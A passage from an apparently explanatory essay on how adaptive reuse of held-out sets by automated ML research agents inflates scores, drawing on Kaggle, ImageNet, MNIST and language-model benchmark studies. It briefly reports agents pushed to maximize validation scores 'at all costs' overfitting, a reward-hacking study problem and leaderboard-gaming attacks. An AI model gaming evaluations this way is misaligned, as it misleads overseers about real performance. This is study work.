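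On a set of 10,000 items, n² is 100 million queries, which would take Karpathy's agent about 780 years at its pace of 350 experiments a day. However, the n² limit applies to the best possible scoring method. With exact scores, which his loop returns, the worst case can occur after about n queries, which would take about a month at the same pace. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theorems leave out constants.

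### Honest searches that resemble the attack

The analysts in these proofs try to make the score wrong. Honest researchers don't, but some of their ordinary habits have a similar structure.

Ensembling is the practice closest to the majority vote. Feldman and colleagues note that their version of the vote, which weights each labeling by its score, uses the same rule as AdaBoost, a standard way to combine weak classifiers. An agent that trains 400 models, keeps those with the best validation scores and averages their predictions follows nearly the same steps. Part of the models' accuracy comes from real patterns they have learned, and that part carries over to new data. But the selection also favors models that happen to suit the validation items, and averaging can add up these small advantages as the vote does. The effect is strongest when the models' errors are independent, and it is weaker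 for models trained on the same data because they tend to share errors.

A loop that keeps every small gain can also reach the √(k/n) rate. Suppose the loop starts with one random labeling of 10,000 items, divided into 400 blocks of 25. In each round, it reverses the labels in one block and keeps the change if the score rises. Each round adds about two correct labels on average, so after 400 rounds the score is about 58%, higher than the majority vote reaches. The gains accumulate because each edit affects different items and leaves earlier lucky gains in place. If every edit changed all the predictions afresh, the loop would be picking the best of many random labelings, and the slower √(log(k)/n) rate would apply. Real edits to training code are probably somewhere in between, since a new learning rate, for example, changes some but not all predictions across the whole set.

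Sun and colleagues measured the inflation in a loop of this kind. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and the loop kept the one with the largest gain on a fixed evaluation set, even if that gain was small. Over 30 runs, the evaluation set overstated the final improvement by an average of 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 points with 10,000. The true improvement was about seven points in both cases. A majority vote of 1,600 random labelings would have inflated the score by 26 points on the smaller set and 12.5 on the larger. Comparing the two set sizes doesn't show which growth rate applied, because both rates have √n in the denominator. Distinguishing the rates would require measuring the gap at different numbers of rounds.

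The gap may be small because the search learned little from the evaluation set. The language model got its feedback from a separate development set, and the loop accepted about 13 changes per run. If the search learned only which changes the loop accepted, about 105 bits would be enough to record its history. But 105 bits would still allow an error of almost 14 points on 2,000 items, so the bit count alone can't explain the small gap. The language model proposed ordinary changes to models, features and settings, and didn't design them to exploit chance patterns in the evaluation items.

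Honest searches also start from models that are already good, which leaves less room to overfit. Suppose a model is certain to be right on 9,000 of 10,000 two-class items and can only guess on the rest. A majority vote of 400 labelings that vary only on the 1,000 hard items would score 69% on them, 19 points above chance. That adds only 1.9 points to the overall score, compared with 6.3 when every item is a guess. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest treating n in these bounds as the number of items that are hard to classify.

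Feldman and colleagues also found that having more classes makes overfitting harder. In the worst case, the number of queries needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They tested this on ImageNet, with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, and gave the attacker the predictions of a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack considered only the model's most likely labels for each image, and inflated accuracy by about three points with 5,000 queries. On a two-class set of the same size, a majority vote of random labelings would gain ten points. They think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out the ImageNet attack by accident, because it takes more sophistication than the two-class version. This argument is less reassuring for agents that can write any code and that try ensembling because it often helps.

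Overfitting may also depend on how much a researcher remembers. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model an analyst as a memory that changes with each answer and determines the next query. In one version, the influence of old answers shrinks by a factor λ at every step. If λ is fixed below 1, k queries can be answered with error that grows only as the square root of log k, as it does without adaptivity. As λ approaches 1, the guarantee weakens toward the √(k/n) rate. The number of past answers that matter is roughly proportional to log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ), which is about 22 for λ = 0.9 and 458 for λ = 0.99. Their motivating analogy is the human tendency to favor recent evidence.

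A research agent may not forget in this way. It can reread its full log before every experiment, and even an agent with no log works on code that contains every edit the loop has accepted. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts who use the held-out set only to check whether a new candidate clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder, their method for limiting leaderboard overfitting. Karpathy's loop does not meet that condition, because it accepts gains of any size and shows the agent every score.

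## How many evaluations research agents run

A high volume of queries would be dangerous on its own if error grew at the worst-case rate of √(k/n), but it would hardly matter at the fixed-list rate. Volume can mean the number of candidates a search scores per day, the number of queries one held-out set receives, or the number of queries a public benchmark receives per year from all its users. Of these, only the second appears in the error bounds.

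### Candidates per day

Several teams have repeated Karpathy's experiment. In *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI*, Belio (2026) ran an agent unattended for 24 hours on a cluster with H100 GPUs (graphics processors). The agent made 198 changes and kept 29. The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs in the cloud, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. That agent submitted about 910 experiments and got valid results from about 700, or roughly 90 an hour, compared with ten an hour on one GPU.

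Agents have also attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target validation loss as efficiently as possible. In one version, competitors may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the recipe that needs the fewest training steps wins. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in this version in two weeks. The company's follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 searches by 18 models. Each search used eight GPUs, and some lasted eight days. The results table in the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* appears to list 811 experiments for the most successful search, by Anthropic's Fable 5.

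Agents evaluate fewer candidates per day when each one takes longer to train. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent that waits for each result can evaluate only 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy Kaggle tasks. Their system uses eight GPUs in parallel, which raises throughput about eightfold. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic ran five agents in parallel on each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the trained models.

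| Search | Candidates | Time | Candidates per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, one agent | 700 | 2 days | 350 |
| Belio, one agent | 198 | 1 day | 198 |
| SkyPilot, one agent, 16 GPUs | about 700 | 8 hours | 2,100 at that pace |
| Prime Intellect, two agents | about 10,000 | 2 weeks | about 700 |
| Prime Intellect, Fable 5, 8 GPUs | 811 | 8.7 days | 93 |
| Chen and colleagues, five agents, nine of the problems | 151–221 each | up to 2 days | at least 75–110 |
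| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 8 GPUs, heavy tasks | 8–160 | 1 day | 8–160 |

Karpathy's 700 runs would take 58 hours on one GPU at five minutes each, so the search must have run past two days, overlapped some runs or cut some short. The Anthropic agents evaluated fewer methods than their hardware allowed. With about 30 minutes of training per method, five agents could train 480 methods in 48 hours, but they scored fewer than half that many on every problem, and only 44 on the tenth (reward hacking). The agents also spent time searching the literature, writing up their methods and waiting for a monitor to approve their code, and a search could end early if its scores stopped improving.

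A single candidate can require several queries. To claim a speedrun record in Prime Intellect's later study, an agent had to train the same recipe eight times. Each method in the Anthropic study received separate scores on three to five benchmarks, so one candidate gave information about several held-out sets.

### Queries from people

Competitions limit human entrants' submissions much more tightly. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, reports that Kaggle usually allows up to five submissions a day. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), a European Space Agency competition on Kaggle, allowed three a day. The search-ranking benchmark *MS MARCO* (2021) allowed each group two runs a month.

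ImageNet's test server limited teams to two submissions a week. In a notice to competitors, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed about 47. SkyPilot's agent runs 200 experiments in a little over two hours.

These limits apply only to the organizers' test data. A competitor can score any number of candidates on examples set aside from the training data, and nobody counts these evaluations. An agent's validation set usually serves the same purpose as those examples, so comparing 350 runs a day with five submissions a day exaggerates the difference. Still, one person is unlikely to train and score hundreds of different models every day without some automated search.

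All entrants in a Kaggle competition share one test set, so the competition's total submissions can also be compared with an agent's evaluations. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* lists the four accuracy-scored competitions with the most submissions, which received 35,247, 24,532, 24,263 and 5,859. Karpathy's agent would need about ten weeks at its reported pace to run 24,263 evaluations. The competition with that total, on speech recognition, used only 3,171 items for its public leaderboard, or almost eight submissions per item. The one with 35,247 submissions, on voting outcomes, had 249,344 public items, or about seven items per submission.

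If the participants had fixed all their submissions in advance, the union bound would give a margin of error of 4.7 points for the speech competition and 0.5 points for the voting competition. At the worst-case adaptive rate, the margin for the speech competition could exceed 100 points, so the theory guaranteed nothing about its public scores. Human participants had therefore already made too many submissions for worst-case theory to offer any protection, and more queries from agents would not cross a new threshold there.

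### Queries over a benchmark's lifetime

A public benchmark receives far more queries than its published records show. On the main speedrun track, which counts training time, METR (2026) found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The number of failed attempts is unknown. If contributors succeeded about as often as Belio's agent, which kept one change in seven, they made about 500 attempts. If they succeeded as rarely as Karpathy's agent, which found one improvement in 35 runs, they made about 2,700. Both estimates are well below the 10,000 runs that two agents made on the optimizer version in two weeks.

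The number of ImageNet queries is harder to estimate because most researchers score their models on 50,000 validation images with public labels, and no server records those scores. As a rough range, if between 100 and 10,000 groups each scored one model every working day for ten years, they would have made 250,000 to 25 million queries, or 25,000 to 2.5 million a year. Running nonstop, Karpathy's agent would make about 128,000 queries a year and SkyPilot's about 790,000. Both rates fall within that yearly range, so a single agent could plausibly query a benchmark as often as the entire field queried ImageNet.

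The group numbers are guesses, but the conclusion about error holds across their range. For candidates fixed in advance, the margin on 50,000 images is 1.3 points at the low end and 1.4 at the high end. At the worst-case adaptive rate, both ends far exceed what 50,000 images can support. A better count of ImageNet queries would not show which rate applies.

These counts support the premise that agents make far more queries than people, but only when one agent is compared with one researcher or competition team. Many agents would have to work on the same public benchmark to make far more queries than a whole field of researchers.

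### What a hundredfold increase in queries requires

Suppose researchers want every score to be within one point of population performance, with 95% confidence for the whole list. For k candidates fixed in advance, solving the union bound for the number of items gives

n = ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²), with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

For 1,000 candidates this is ln(40,000)/0.0002, or about 53,000 items. For 100,000 candidates it is ln(4,000,000)/0.0002, or about 76,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 11,500 items.

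The table compares this with two less favorable cases. In the first, taking the majority vote of random labelings inflates a score by about (1/π)√(k/n), so keeping the inflation to one point (ε = 0.01) takes k/(π²ε²) items. In the second, every query uses its own fresh data, and each needs 18,400 items for a one-point margin, even if the 95% confidence applies to each score separately rather than to all of them at once.

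| Candidates | Fixed in advance, one shared set | Majority vote, one shared set | Fresh items for every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53,000 | 1.0 million | 18 million |
| 10,000 | 64,000 | 10 million | 184 million |
| 100,000 | 76,000 | 101 million | 1.8 billion |

A hundredfold increase in candidates requires 43% more items in the first case and a hundred times as many in the other two. Scoring methods that add noise allow up to about n² queries on n items, so a hundred times as many queries requires roughly ten times as many items.

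The excess from lucky selection also grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, it would rise from about one point for 1,000 candidates to 1.3 points for 100,000. The risk therefore depends mostly on how the search uses the scores, and little on throughput alone.

Searches of very different lengths can extract similar amounts of information from a held-out set. Recording which 20 of Karpathy's 700 runs succeeded takes about 128 bits, and recording which 29 of Belio's 198 did takes about 115. If the agents had learned only which changes the loop kept, Karpathy's would have learned only slightly more than Belio's from three and a half times as many queries. Both agents also saw the scores themselves, so they may have learned much more.

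Running experiments in parallel gives an agent fewer chances to react to results. SkyPilot's agent launched 10 to 13 experiments at once, so its 700 results arrived in roughly 60 batches. The search was therefore less adaptive than 700 sequential runs, but parallel runs can still overfit the test set, because the majority vote needs only one round of feedback.

In one comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight agents that started each attempt from scratch, with no memory of earlier ones. The agents improved quickly for a few hours, then leveled off at about the performance of a single GPU running the adaptive search. Their candidates did not depend on earlier scores, so the logarithmic bound applied, but most of the extra computing power was wasted. Agents benefit from running more evaluations mainly because they learn from earlier results, and this learning also lets them adapt to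 the sample.

### What limits the number of runs

Cost does little to limit the number of evaluations when models are small. SkyPilot's search cost about $270 including the agent's fees, or just under 40 cents per valid experiment. At that price, 100,000 experiments would cost about $38,000. The speedrun by two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $32,000 at SkyPilot's hourly price, or about $3 a run. Candidates that take hours to train are much more expensive, and an agent may score only a few dozen of them before its budget runs out.

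Developers can get around this by searching on small proxy models. Karpathy expects AI companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", Kahn reports. Most evaluations would then use small models, and only a few finalists would need a full-sized run. But if developers score the larger models on the same validation text, any choice that suited the peculiarities of that text at small scale may still look good at large scale. Promotion removes this bias only if the larger models are scored on new items.

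Returns also diminish as a search continues. In SkyPilot's search, the first 200 experiments lowered the validation score by 0.022 bits per byte, the next 500 by 0.007, and the last 200 or so by almost nothing. As real differences between candidates shrink, noise makes up more of any apparent gain. Identical code also scored about 0.005 better on the faster of the two GPU types, because it completed more training steps in five minutes. This difference was five times the largest improvement the agent found late in the search. The agent detected this and began to confirm its best candidates on the faster GPUs, where one setting that had sometimes won on the slower type consistently lost.

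Agents also tend to search narrowly, so they try fewer different ideas than the number of runs suggests. Prime Intellect found that the two agents in the speedrun were good at sweeping over settings and combining known methods, but an agent could spend hours on the same few settings. When the instructions required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. In the larger study, which cut off internet access, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas and none produced a fundamentally new method. More experiments also did not reliably bring more progress. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record with what appear to be 811 experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% with 963.

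## What Kaggle and ImageNet showed about test-set reuse

The error bounds guaranteed almost nothing about scores on the busiest human leaderboards, but those scores could still have been accurate. To find out, researchers compared them with scores on fresh data. Kaggle had already set such data aside in its competitions, but for ImageNet and other image benchmarks, researchers had to collect or recover new test images.

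### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle entrants submit predictions for every item in an unlabeled test set. Kaggle has randomly divided this set into a public part and a private part, and entrants don't know which items belong to which. The server scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score until the deadline. The private scores then decide the winners.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They used the private score to estimate population performance and subtracted it from the public score to estimate the generalization gap.

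Of these competitions, 34 used accuracy as the metric. In 29 of them, the average gap over all submissions was within about two points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. The other five had larger gaps and unusual data. One, on detecting surfaces with a robot, did not split its data at random. Three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 items. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. On 100 items, the measured accuracy of a submission with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so luck alone can produce a large gap. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. The 86 competitions with other metrics looked similar, although Kaggle's data did not allow error bars for them.

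The submissions with the highest public scores are the most likely to have overfitted. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public set than on the private one. Their accuracy was around 55% on 59,657 public items, which gives a standard error of 0.20 points. Picking the top tenth of many equally good submissions would inflate their average by at most 0.36 points, so adaptation to the public set may explain part of the gap. But in the speech-recognition contest, where the public set was heavily reused, the top tenth scored about a point higher on the private set.

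Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether a random split could explain the gaps in the four largest accuracy competitions. In most cases the gaps were larger than chance would produce. They were most unusual among the top tenth of submissions and least unusual among teams' first submissions, which had no earlier scores to adapt to. This suggests that entrants adapted to the public set, but the effect was small.

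Gaps can be much larger when the private data come from a later period. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found an average difference of 5–10% between public and private scores in competitions up to mid-2025. That figure mixes many metrics and includes competitions that split their data by time. In one of these, on forecasting Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June as in earlier years. Sales did not follow the usual trend in June 2016, and those teams ranked poorly. More data from the public period would not have revealed the mistake.

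In a competition to detect the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. This is close to the loop an automated research agent runs. The team's performance curve had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing on the private data. Scores in the top ten were close, so the fall in rank doesn't imply a large difference in score.

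The top run fell less on *MS MARCO*, where it ranked first on the public queries and third or fourth on average on the private ones. But the private set had only 45queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so noise could explain the change.

### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the same collection as the original images, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, which had also supplied images for the original. They labeled the new images using the original procedures, then compared how models from a decade of research scored on the old and new test sets.

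Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide the difference for each model into three parts:

original score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the model's original test score minus its population performance on the original source. The distribution gap is the difference in population performance between the original source and the new one. Sampling error is the random variation from which new images were drawn, and is usually no more than one percentage point with 10,000 images.

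One model's drop cannot show how much comes from adaptation and how much from the distribution, but a comparison of many models can help. Later models benefited from more years of tuning on the same test images, so adaptation should have inflated their scores the most, and they should have lost the most on new images. Instead they lost less. The fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

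ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet test set came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. The ranking of models also barely changed. The top model on the original set fell to third on the new one and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new set.

A slope above one is weaker evidence than it seems, because harder images can produce it even without any difference in adaptation. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill s. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is

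Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. Strong classifiers then lose fewer points because they are closer to 100%. A stricter test for adaptation is whether later models did worse than this shift predicts. The table takes the size of the shift from one early method on each benchmark and applies it to later models.

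| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Predicted new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | sets the shift |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | sets the shift |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

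On CIFAR-10, the predictions were within half a point of the actual results, so the later models show no sign of extra adaptation. On ImageNet, the later models did 1 to 1.5 points worse than predicted. Adaptation could explain that shortfall, but so could new images that vary more in difficulty. The shortfall is small compared with the 26 points of progress between AlexNet and the best model.

Neither the slope nor this stricter test can detect adaptation that inflates every model's score equally. Recht and colleagues note that detecting it would probably require a new sample from exactly the same source as the original test set.

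### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from small differences in how people had labeled the images. An image's selection frequency is the share of online workers who judged that it matched its label. On test sets with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. The researchers based their main results on the first set because its frequencies were closest to those of the original images.

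*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was biased. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The new Flickr candidates also matched their labels less well on average than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a filter. An ImageNet image with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore likely to have a higher true frequency, while a Flickr image with the same measurement was likely to have a lower one, through the same winner's curse that affects selected models.

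Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the earlier measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. After adjusting for this gap, they estimated an average accuracy drop of 3.6 points (± 1.5) rather than 11.7, so flawed matching explained about 70% of the original drop. The flawed matching may also have made the new images more varied in difficulty, which could account for the shortfall in the table.

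The correction removes most of the drop that adaptation might have explained, but it also weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected slope is 1.01 (± 0.09), so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new set than on the old one. If the slope were 0.92, the low end of that interval, about two of the 26 points of progress since AlexNet would not have carried over to the new set. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from adaptation, other differences between the image sources, or both.

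### The lost MNIST digits

For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, a sample from almost exactly the same source did exist. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original scans.

After 25 years of reuse, error rates were only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points higher on the recovered digits than on the original test set. The error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08% for a classic neural network and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model. The models ranked in nearly the same order, and the best model stayed first. The error rate also rose by 0.24 points for a nearest-neighbor method with only one setting to tune, so some of the increase is probably unrelated to tuning.

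Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to paired comparisons on the same digits. Suppose two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits, where the first alone gets 40 digits wrong and the second alone gets 10 wrong. The second is better with 95% confidence, even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons planned in advance. If each classifier had a separate error bar instead, 50 experiments would be too many to tell the two apart. The ranking of models on a reused test set can therefore stay correct long after their absolute scores have become unreliable.

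### Leaked items and reused scores in language models

Language models complicate this kind of study because they may have trained on the test questions. An early case is GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

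Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old test questions tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had memorized questions. But one of the models with the largest gaps assigned the old questions a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that its training may have indirectly revealed correct reasoning steps. Other developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen among saved versions of a model by benchmark score. Only the last of these practices reuses test scores, and it isn't possible to tell from GSM1k how much it contributed to the gaps.

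*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case of leakage. Researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public benchmark items, and it scored well on leaderboards without generalizing meaningfully.

Researchers can isolate the effect of reusing test scores by controlling both the training data and the search. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two simple recognition datasets and three language tasks. For each of eight architectures per task, they made 30 random data splits and trained 30 random hyperparameter configurations on each. They compared the test accuracy of the configuration that did best on the validation set with that of the configuration that did best on the test set.

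Choosing models on the test set inflated accuracy on all five tasks, but the effect was mild compared with other sources of noise, such as the choice of data split. Both methods often led to the same model. Architectures kept nearly the same ranking when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. Tuning only one this way gives it an unfair advantage, and the paper cites a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of drug-property leaderboards.

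Because the configurations were random, this experiment measured the inflation from picking the luckiest score, not from adapting to earlier scores. It also involved far fewer candidates than an agent's search. If all candidates were equally good, luck would inflate the best score among 700 only about 1.5 times as much as the best among 30. Adapting to earlier scores could inflate it further.

### How far the human record applies to agents

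Kaggle's rules may have prevented some overfitting. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle limited how often entrants could resubmit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores it showed them. At five submissions a day, a team could make about 450 in three months, which is fewer than the number of experiments Karpathy's agent ran in two days. Kaggle leaderboards therefore show what happens when many teams each make a limited number of queries, but are weaker evidence about one long adaptive search. ImageNet's validation images are better evidence about such a search because their labels were public and nobody limited their use.

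The private set also gave Kaggle entrants a reason not to chase their public scores, but an agent that only has to improve its validation score lacks that reason. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize their validation score at all costs, that score was over 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These agents had far more access than Kaggle entrants, who never saw the test labels.

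People also tend to stop when more work seems unlikely to help, while an agent can continue overnight. In the earlier example of a loop whose edits make no difference, going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 would add only about 2.3 edits accepted by luck, but the extra runs would do more damage in a search where lucky gains accumulate.

Publication may have protected human researchers' benchmarks in another way. If researchers mostly publish and build on clear improvements, many small lucky gains never influence later work. But publication also favors models with inflated scores. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had been selected this way, and their improvements still carried over to new images.

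This protection may depend on a benchmark having only one score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that language-model benchmarks often report results on many tasks, which means many more submissions can rank first on at least one of them. They prove that the number of test items needed in the worst case for k submissions grows only as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but as √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k.

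Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission sent every question to one of two language models at random, and the attacker combined the submissions using the leaderboard's feedback. The leaderboard showed either only new records in the average score or the task scores of each submission, unless an earlier one had scored at least as well on every task. The attacker finished first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials with the average score and 95% with task scores. An agent that reads a separate score for each task therefore gets the riskier kind of feedback. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would cause the same problem.

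The evidence from human researchers also comes largely from years of large gains. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the best ImageNet model scored 26 points higher than AlexNet. That gap is about 150 times the standard error of a score on 50,000 images, so noise had little influence on which models looked better. Late in an agent's search, improvements can be smaller than the noise. MNIST provides a small example from human research. Among networks with 300 to 1,100 hidden units, the best size was 700 on the original digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but the differences were not statistically significant, and choosing the wrong size lowered accuracy very little. An agent may make hundreds of such choices, each building on the last, and human research provides little evidence about how the errors add up.

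## Why similar candidates overfit less

How quickly a long search overfits depends partly on how similar its candidates are. If two models get the same validation items right and wrong, they get the same score, so the second model gives the search no new chance of a lucky result. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Horia Mania and colleagues proposed such similarity as one reason why image benchmarks had remained reliable despite so much reuse.

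### How shared errors reduce selection bias

Mania and colleagues define the similarity η of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random item. As in the earlier paired comparison, only the items on which the models disagree add noise to the difference between their scores, so its standard error is at most

√((1 − η)/n).

If two models agree on 99% of 10,000 test items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.1 percentage points. So if the first model's score is accurate, the second's is unlikely to be far off.

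Similarity also depends on accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors still have a similarity of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The error correlation ρ removes this effect, because it is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both models are wrong on a share p of the population, then

1 − η = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates have scores with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.3 points, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero over many test sets. Only the separate parts cause the winner's curse. The selection bias is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces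 it from 0.97 points to 0.43.

| Error correlation | Similarity at 90% accuracy | Bias of the best of 1,000 (points) | Independent candidates with the same bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 0.97 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 92.8% | 0.61 | about 30 |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 0.43 | 8 or 9 |
| 0.95 | 99.1% | 0.22 | 2 or 3 |

Shared errors also make it easier to pick the best candidate, because they reduce the noise that separates candidates in the shrinkage formula from σ² to (1 − ρ)σ². In the earlier example with a true spread of 0.3 points, half of the winner's lead was luck. With a correlation of 0.8, real quality accounts for 0.89 points of the lead and luck for 0.18.

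### Agreement among image classifiers

To turn this into a guarantee, Mania and colleagues use a set of reference models. Every candidate must have a similarity of at least η with a reference whose population error is no higher than its own, and with another whose error is no lower. If N references are enough for this, then for k candidates fixed in advance

P(some score misses by at least ε) ≤ 2N exp(−nε²/2) + 2k exp(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

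The first term covers references whose own scores are far off, and the second covers candidates whose scores deviate from their references' scores. As η approaches 1, the second term vanishes, leaving only the term for the N references.

This formula is too loose to give 95% confidence on ImageNet, because with 50,000 images and a margin of one point, its first term is at least 0.16 even for a single reference. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities numerically from the agreement they measured among 66 ImageNet models. The average similarity over all 2,145 pairs was 0.85, but would have been 0.62 if the models' errors had been independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, a similarity of 0.85 implies an error correlation of about 0.6.

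For models with that accuracy, the ordinary union bound lets researchers score 257,397 of them to within one point, with 95% confidence. Taking similarity into account raises the number about fourfold. The gain in precision is small, because the margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. For the original 257,397, the margin would shrink from 1 point to about 0.95.

The test set can be safely reused for about 100 million models under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and the models make independent errors on the rest. The data only partly fit this assumption. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, but all 66 were wrong on 4.7%, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent. Mania and colleagues think this departure probably makes even more reuse safe.

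The study also examined two automated searches on CIFAR-10. The first was a random search over 320 configurations of a single type of network, and its models agreed more than they would if their errors were independent. The second used DARTS, an automated network design method that chose candidates adaptively. Twenty random designs from that search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 93.8% for independent errors. The error correlation is again about 0.6, so the DARTS candidates shared errors about as strongly as the ImageNet models did. Their higher similarity comes mostly from their higher accuracy.

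### Small edits can still add up

In an adaptive search, the references must cover every candidate the search could have reached under any sequence of scores, including those it never evaluated. If a small enough set of references does this, the error grows as about k^(1/4)/√n instead of √(k/n), an improvement similar to that from adding noise to the scores. However, for 400 queries on 10,000 items, the required similarity is about 99.97%, so a candidate could differ from its references on only about three items. Even then, the guaranteed margin would be 27 points.

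A loop can overfit even when each candidate is similar to the one before it. In the earlier example, a loop reversed labels in blocks of 25, so each candidate agreed with the previous one on 99.75% of the items. After 400 rounds, the score was still about eight points too high. Because the edits changed different items, the final labeling agreed with the first on only about half of the items, and the loop could have ended at any of 2⁴⁰⁰ labelings. An agent that makes small edits to a training script could have the same problem if each edit affects different predictions.

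### Many classes and fading memory

Similarity is one of several properties that may have protected human benchmarks. Another is the number of classes, which Feldman and colleagues found makes overfitting harder. With m equally likely classes, the score of a random labeling has a standard deviation of about 1/√(mn) when m is large. On 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for two classes and 0.1 for a hundred, so each lucky guess contributes less to a majority vote. They prove that k queries can raise accuracy above the chance level of 1/m by at most the order of

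max(√(k ln(n)/(mn)), k ln(n)/n).

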